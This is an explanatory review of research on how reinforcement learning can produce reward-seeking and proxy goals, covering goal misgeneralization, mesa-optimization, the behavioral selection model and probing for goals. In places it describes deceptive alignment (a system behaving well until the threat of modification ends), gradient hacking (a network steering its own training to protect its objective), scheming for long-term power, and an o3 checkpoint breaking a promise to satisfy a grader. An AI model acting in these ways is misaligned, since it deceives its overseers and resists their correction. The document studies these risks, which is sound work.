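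Let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward, a its average reward when it does, and b its average reward when it doesn't. The expected reward is

R = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the model adjusts their log-odds, which can take any value. Gradient ascent on R changes them at these rates:

log-odds of p: p(1 − p)(a − b)

log-odds of a: αₐ · p · a(1 − a)

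log-odds of b: α_b · (1 − p) · b(1 − b)

The constants αₐ and α_b, which the essay calls learnabilities, set how fast each skill improves with practice. The first rate is positive only while reasoning about reward works better than local skill. Because of the factors p and 1 − p, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. The gate between Gibson and colleagues' two circuits has the same structure, with predictive accuracy in place of reward.

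Suppose the model reasons about reward 1% of the time and earns 0.8 when it does and 0.2 when it doesn't. Both learnabilities are 1. The log-odds of reward-seeking initially rise at a rate of 0.006, while the log-odds of the local skill rise at 0.158, about 27 times as fast. By the time the local skill also earns 0.8, the model still reasons about reward only 1.04% of the time. The pressure toward reward-seeking is then zero, and it soon turns negative because the local skill keeps improving while reward-seeking gets almost no practice.

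If the local skill were learned fifty times more slowly, the gap would last long enough for reward-seeking to take over. Reward-seeking can also take over without an initial advantage if its skill improves quickly enough to surpass the local one. In either case, the outcome depends on the size and duration of the gap in reward.

### Why more varied training might matter

The essay's main prediction is that training on more varied environments makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about what a grader will reward could help with many tasks, whereas a habit that works in one environment may be useless in another.

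Suppose that every increase in the tendency to reason about reward in one environment produces half as large an increase in every other environment, while neither skill transfers at all. With N similar environments, the tendency grows 1 + (N − 1)/2 times as fast as with one, but the local skills grow no faster. In the example above, reward-seeking would then take over with about 50 environments, or about 500 if the model initially reasoned about reward only 0.1% of the time.

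*Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relationship. The number of environments needed rises as the initial tendency falls, roughly following a straight line on a log-log plot. The relationship also held in simulations of up to 10,000 environments with varied similarity, starting skills and learnability. These simulations assumed that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

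The prediction depends on that last assumption. If local skills transfer better, adding environments can speed up their learning more than it speeds up the learning of reward-seeking, which makes reward-seeking less likely. Commenters on the essay pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes widely without being reward-seeking. One wanted the model to include a penalty for learning each skill. A single widely useful strategy might then replace many local ones, but reward-seeking might not be worth learning if it still required the local skills.

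The essay describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. It assumes that every response either is or isn't reward-seeking, that a single number represents the tendency to seek reward in each environment, and that the effects of transfer simply add together. It also assumes that improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. If it did help, reward-seeking would be easier to learn. The essay therefore proposes testing the equations in small language models, where researchers can set the initial tendency and measure transfer, and says existing large training runs are too complicated to test each assumption separately.

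Reward-seeking did increase in one large training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted a conflicting one. They then swapped the two preferences and measured how far the model's behavior followed the grader.

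In one task, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. On a set of 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader over other authorities also grew during training, while its preferences among the other authorities changed much less. This makes it less likely that the model just became more sensitive to the documents in general.

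These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward, but they don't test the toy model's explanation. Højmark and colleagues didn't measure how quickly the two skills improved or whether either transferred between environments. They also followed only one training run and didn't compare it with a run on fewer or less varied environments.

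## What follows for goals learned inside a network

Training can produce a system that pursues something other than what its designers intended. The way a network divides its gradient suggests one explanation, which has four steps:

1. Training strengthens a component when this lowers the loss, given what the other components already do.
2. A circuit that tracks a proxy, something that usually accompanies the intended aim, may become useful before a circuit that tracks the aim itself.
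3. Once the proxy circuit gives good results on most of the training data, too little error remains to teach the network the intended aim.
4. The network therefore pursues the proxy in new situations where the proxy and the aim diverge.

The claim that training strengthens useful components follows almost directly from the definition of the conditional loss. But a reward can also strengthen a component by accident, and a useless component can remain if its gradient is zero. The rest of the argument depends on facts about particular networks and tasks.

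### Why a proxy might come first

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that gradient descent tends to develop computations with few dependencies before those with many. For example, a cleaning robot could aim either to collect dust or to have clean floors. Both aims require it to predict how its movements affect the dust it collects. Aiming for clean floors may also require it to work out how collecting dust relates to cleanliness, but this is of little use until the first prediction works. The second computation therefore receives almost no gradient at first, much like the interdependent parts of an induction head.

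Hubinger and colleagues call this an informal argument. It predicts only the order of learning, and they expect that a system might become better aligned after mastering the proxy. Something else, such as a lack of remaining error, would have to prevent that improvement.

A network can also learn a proxy for reasons unrelated to order. In another of their examples, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp lit behave identically in training. Proxies can also take less computation. Humans would find it hard to work out how every meal affects their number of descendants, whereas hunger is a simple guide that worked well in the past.

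### The agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case that fits the argument. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills carry over to new levels but it appears to pursue the wrong goal.

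An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a study of a possible remedy, reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent could have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so collecting the coin in more than half of the levels is little evidence that it was seeking the coin.

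The agents' behavior also fits more than one proxy, since they might have been moving right or heading for the wall at the end. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agents went through it all 114 times they reached it. This suggests that the actor, the part that chooses actions, had learned to move right. The critic, which estimates future reward and helps determine the actor's updates, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and the critic train on different losses, and here they learned different proxies for the same reward.

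### Starvation and other explanations

No published experiment appears to have shown that gradient starvation caused the CoinRun result. Langosco and colleagues attribute it mainly to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favor some solutions over others. In the original levels, moving right always led to the coin, so an agent could earn the same reward by learning to move right, to go to the coin, or both. Starvation could explain why it didn't learn both, since an agent that already finishes every level has no error left to learn about coins from. But a strong enough bias towards moving right would produce the same behavior without starvation.

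Researchers could test for starvation by keeping the levels unchanged and weakening the gradient to the components that compute "move right", much as Gibson and colleagues did with the first step of the induction head. If coin-seeking then developed, competition would be the more likely explanation. Langosco and colleagues changed the levels instead, and their results count against the strongest version of the argument. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' ability to seek it. If an agent that only moves right still hit the coin in half of those levels, it would miss only 1% of the available reward, yet that was enough to teach coin-seeking. Each missed coin may produce a large update because the critic had predicted a reward, just as counterexamples to a shortcut produce large gradients in classifiers.

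The proxy was more persistent in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, so perhaps agents learned from the remaining error only to search briefly at the end. In a replication of CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find them anywhere, so how long a proxy persists depends on the task.

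*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers an explanation of goal misgeneralization that doesn't depend on what the agent learns first. If the proxy fails in one level in 1,000 and the agent loses at most one point each time, pursuing the proxy lowers its average score by at most 0.001 points. Training that stops within 0.001 points of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent that pursues the proxy. The paper proposes minimizing the agent's expected regret, its shortfall from the best achievable reward, in the situations where that shortfall is largest. Rare levels then get full weight, and the paper proves that coming close to this objective prevents goal misgeneralization in the setting it studies.

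The remedy in *CoinRun* also suggests that the original rewards did not fully specify the goal. The researchers let an agent continue learning on the test levels without reward information. This agent went back for coins where the standard agent got stuck.

### Earlier goals that hold back later ones

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing whether an early goal blocks a later one. Their agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object with a particular color and shape. Some agents trained on only one object, while others went on to train on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including objects it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing,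 a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often.

An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did, and its preference for red grew stronger. Across the agents trained in two stages, a new feature gained less value when the old and new goals shared their other feature than when they had nothing in common.

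Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, an object's value v is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training on a goal changes the values of both its features at a rate proportional to

(1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)),

where σ(v) is the predicted probability of reaching the goal, and learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. Suppose τ = 1 and all values start at zero. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to cross. Without the earlier training, cross would have reached 0.5. The earlier goal limits what the agent learns about the cross in the same way that a limited what b learned in the two-number example.

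The researchers describe their findings as consistent with gradient starvation and with loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn as training continues. Loss of plasticity doesn't easily explain the effect of sharing a feature, because the agents in both groups had trained in two stages. But the researchers measured choices rather than gradients, and they trained each agent with a single random seed. Training order had real effects, but they explained only a small part of the agents' preferences. A version of the model that ignored order had an error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full model and 0.368 for random guessing.

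The feature that becomes the proxy also seems to depend on the setup. Brown and Young's agents usually gave more weight to shape than to color. But in another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Learned optimizers with objectives of their own

An agent could learn to run right as a habit, without comparing possible outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. A mesa-objective can agree with the training objective on all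 the training data but diverge from it elsewhere.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a mesa-optimizer as the network itself and warns against imagining it as a small agent inside a larger network. The paper's argument therefore doesn't require any layer or head to have its own objective. Evidence that a layer had received an unusual training signal wouldn't show that the network was a mesa-optimizer either. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

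Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, a way a wrong objective could survive long training. It requires a mesa-optimizer that has an objective extending beyond changes to its parameters, can model what training selects for, and predicts that the threat of modification will end. Behaving as its designers want until then would serve its objective. Because this behavior would reveal little about the objective, training would put little pressure on it, though random drift or a bias toward simpler computations might still change the objective.

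As in gradient starvation, the existing computation persists because training has little error to correct, but here the system produces good results as part of a plan. The argument was theoretical, and its proponents thought that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

### Reward as a force that shapes behavior

Alex Turner has argued that a trained system's goal is not necessarily reward. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to rewarded actions, which produces a collection of drives that are active in particular contexts. A robot rewarded for picking up trash might learn to reach for any trash it sees nearby, without representing reward at all. The policy gradient supports the claim that reward strengthens these computations, because it works whether or not the network represents the reward. The CoinRun agents also fit Turner's view, because they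 seemed to have learned to move right, not to seek reward.

The shaping view doesn't rule out a system that learns to seek reward, and the results of Højmark and colleagues suggest that this can happen in a large model. The view also doesn't specify which drives will form.

The behavioral selection model tries to be more specific. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, any computation that influences what the system does. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. The model identifies three kinds of motivation that can all produce the behavior training selects most strongly:

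| Motivation | What the system aims at | What to expect after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or influence over the system's later behavior, for its own sake | Somewhat likely to keep following local selection pressures |
| Scheming | A distant outcome, with continued influence as a means to it | Attempts to gain long-term power |
| A kludge of drives | A mixture of narrower aims that together earn high reward | Depends heavily on the mixture |

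The motivation the designers intended may do worse than all of these. If some of the tests used to grade a coding system are wrong, a system that wants to write correct code will score lower than one that wants to pass the tests. But the most strongly selected motivation isn't always the one the system ends up with. Earlier training can make some motivations more likely from the start, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen behavior the system never tries.

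A 2026 clarification of the model emphasizes that the three kinds of motivation can lead to the same behavior in training and very different behavior later. It also says that the model simplifies how motivations form and omits reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main source of an AI system's motivations.

The selection model predicts a system's motivations by considering which ones would cause the behavior that training favors. Gradient starvation could prevent such a motivation from developing before training ends, because an earlier one already produces behavior that earns most of the reward. Proponents of the model accept that it would predict poorly if each stage of training depended strongly on what the system had already learned. In the original CoinRun levels, moving right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so selection by reward alone doesn't explain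 which one the agents learned.

### Whether part of a network could steer its own updates

In the essay *Gradient hacking*, Evan Hubinger suggests that a deceptively aligned system might influence how training changes it. Because the gradient depends on how a network computes its output, a system that understood its training might arrange its computation so that changing its objective would raise the loss. Gradient descent would then tend to leave the objective alone. Unlike gradient starvation, this scenario assumes a capable system that already has an objective and a plan to protect it.

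In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Richard Ngo doubts that a system could protect an objective by committing to perform badly. He argues that the commitment offers no protection if the system never has to carry it out. If the system does carry it out, its performance suffers, and gradient descent will tend to weaken whatever caused the failure. Ngo allows that a sufficiently intelligent and determined system might still be hard to change.

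In EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, Leo Gao treats the training objective and the system's own objective as two functions of the same parameters. Gao considers it confused to picture gradient hacking in the usual way, as an agent inside a larger network deliberately reshaping the loss. On Gao's description, the supposed agent consists of parameters that training is also changing.

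Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) develops this reply. Gradient descent changes all the parameters at once. If one subnetwork makes another produce worse answers, training changes the first subnetwork's internal weights, the connections between the two, and the second subnetwork's response. Each change reduces the harm. According to the essay, a harmful subnetwork probably could not last long under ideal gradient descent on a fixed distribution of independent examples.

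The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The essay relies partly on its author's failed attempts to build such a subnetwork by hand. A commenter on Hubinger's essay also described a small classifier with a planted mistake. The mistake was meant to resist correction, but further training corrected it.

The reply is weaker when gradients are close to zero. Suppose a subnetwork's harmful contribution is the product of two equal weights, and the loss is half the square of that contribution. If the contribution starts at 1 and training takes very small steps, it falls to 1/(1 + 2t) after training time t. It takes about 5 units of time to reach 0.1, about 50 to reach 0.01, and about 500 to reach 0.001. Gradient descent can therefore leave small harms in place long after it has removed large ones. A component that is inactive on the training data receives no gradient from the loss. Conjecture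 accepts that a harmful subnetwork in a very flat region might survive an entire training run.

In answer to Ngo, Hubinger similarly argues that a deceptive system might have almost perfect loss, in which case it would have to resist only random drift and the biases of the training method. Ngo replies that advanced systems will face tasks too complex for perfect scores, and that developers can keep making the tasks harder. Even when a flat region lets a component survive, its survival doesn't show that it is steering the updates.

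In reinforcement learning, a system's behavior can also determine what data it is later trained on. If the system avoids an action, it avoids any update that the action would have produced. Conjecture accepts that this gives a system another way to influence its training. A system can do this without planning to, as Arora and colleagues' policies did when they stopped attempting their tasks. None of these essays reports a case of ordinary training producing a system that deliberately steered its own updates.

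### Signals, computations and goals

A component can have a different training signal, a different computation or a separate goal without having the other two, though people sometimes treat the three as the same thing. Two experts in a language model that process different random halves of the data may learn almost the same function, even though they receive different gradients. The heads of one attention layer can learn very different functions from the same error signal at each token. A head that lowers the logit of a repeated name performs a different computation from a head that raises it, but this doesn't mean that either head has a goal.

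Calling something a goal usually implies more flexibility. We expect a system with a goal to choose different actions in different circumstances to reach the same result, and perhaps to represent that result internally. The CoinRun agents showed some of this flexibility, because they reached the right-hand end of many unfamiliar levels with different obstacles. But the whole agent did this, rather than any one layer. In the behavioral selection model, "motivation" has a weaker sense. It is a description that helps predict behavior, and it need not correspond to a mechanism in the network.

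### Looking for goals inside networks

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such a mechanism in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model read a text version of a grid and moved one square at a time toward a goal. The researchers used probes, which are small networks trained to recover information from a model's internal activity. One probe identified about 70% of the grid's squares correctly, and its best guess of the goal's location was on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids. Another probe, using activity recorded after the model had reasoned, predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

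The researchers also checked the model's moves against the map that the probe recovered. On average, 82.5% were optimal on that map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the recovered map. The model might therefore have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate picture of its surroundings. Some of these matches would occur by chance, though, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid.

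To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity recorded when it processed a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Doing this in one layer, at the positions the probes had read, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. The probes therefore show that the information was present, but not that the model used the representation they found. The goal also came from the prompt, so finding its location inside the model is weak evidence about any goal the model acquired in training.

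A behavioral test in the same study is more relevant to proxy goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. After the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in agents rewarded for opening chests with keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

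Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can find goals by probing a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no common pattern. But the experiment is only weak evidence for this, because networks with different starting weights can arrange the same computation differently. A probe given only the weights might fail even if running the network on a few examples would reveal its task.

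Their conceptual objection, that the same behavior can fit several goals, is harder to answer. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behavior so far may fit all three. The passable wall in CoinRun showed that the agents weren't trying to stop at the wall, but "move right" is only one of many descriptions that fit what they did. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a chosen model of goals fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They recommend studying how goal-directed behavior develops in realistic simulations, where researchers can change the circumstances and observe the system without first deciding what its goal is.
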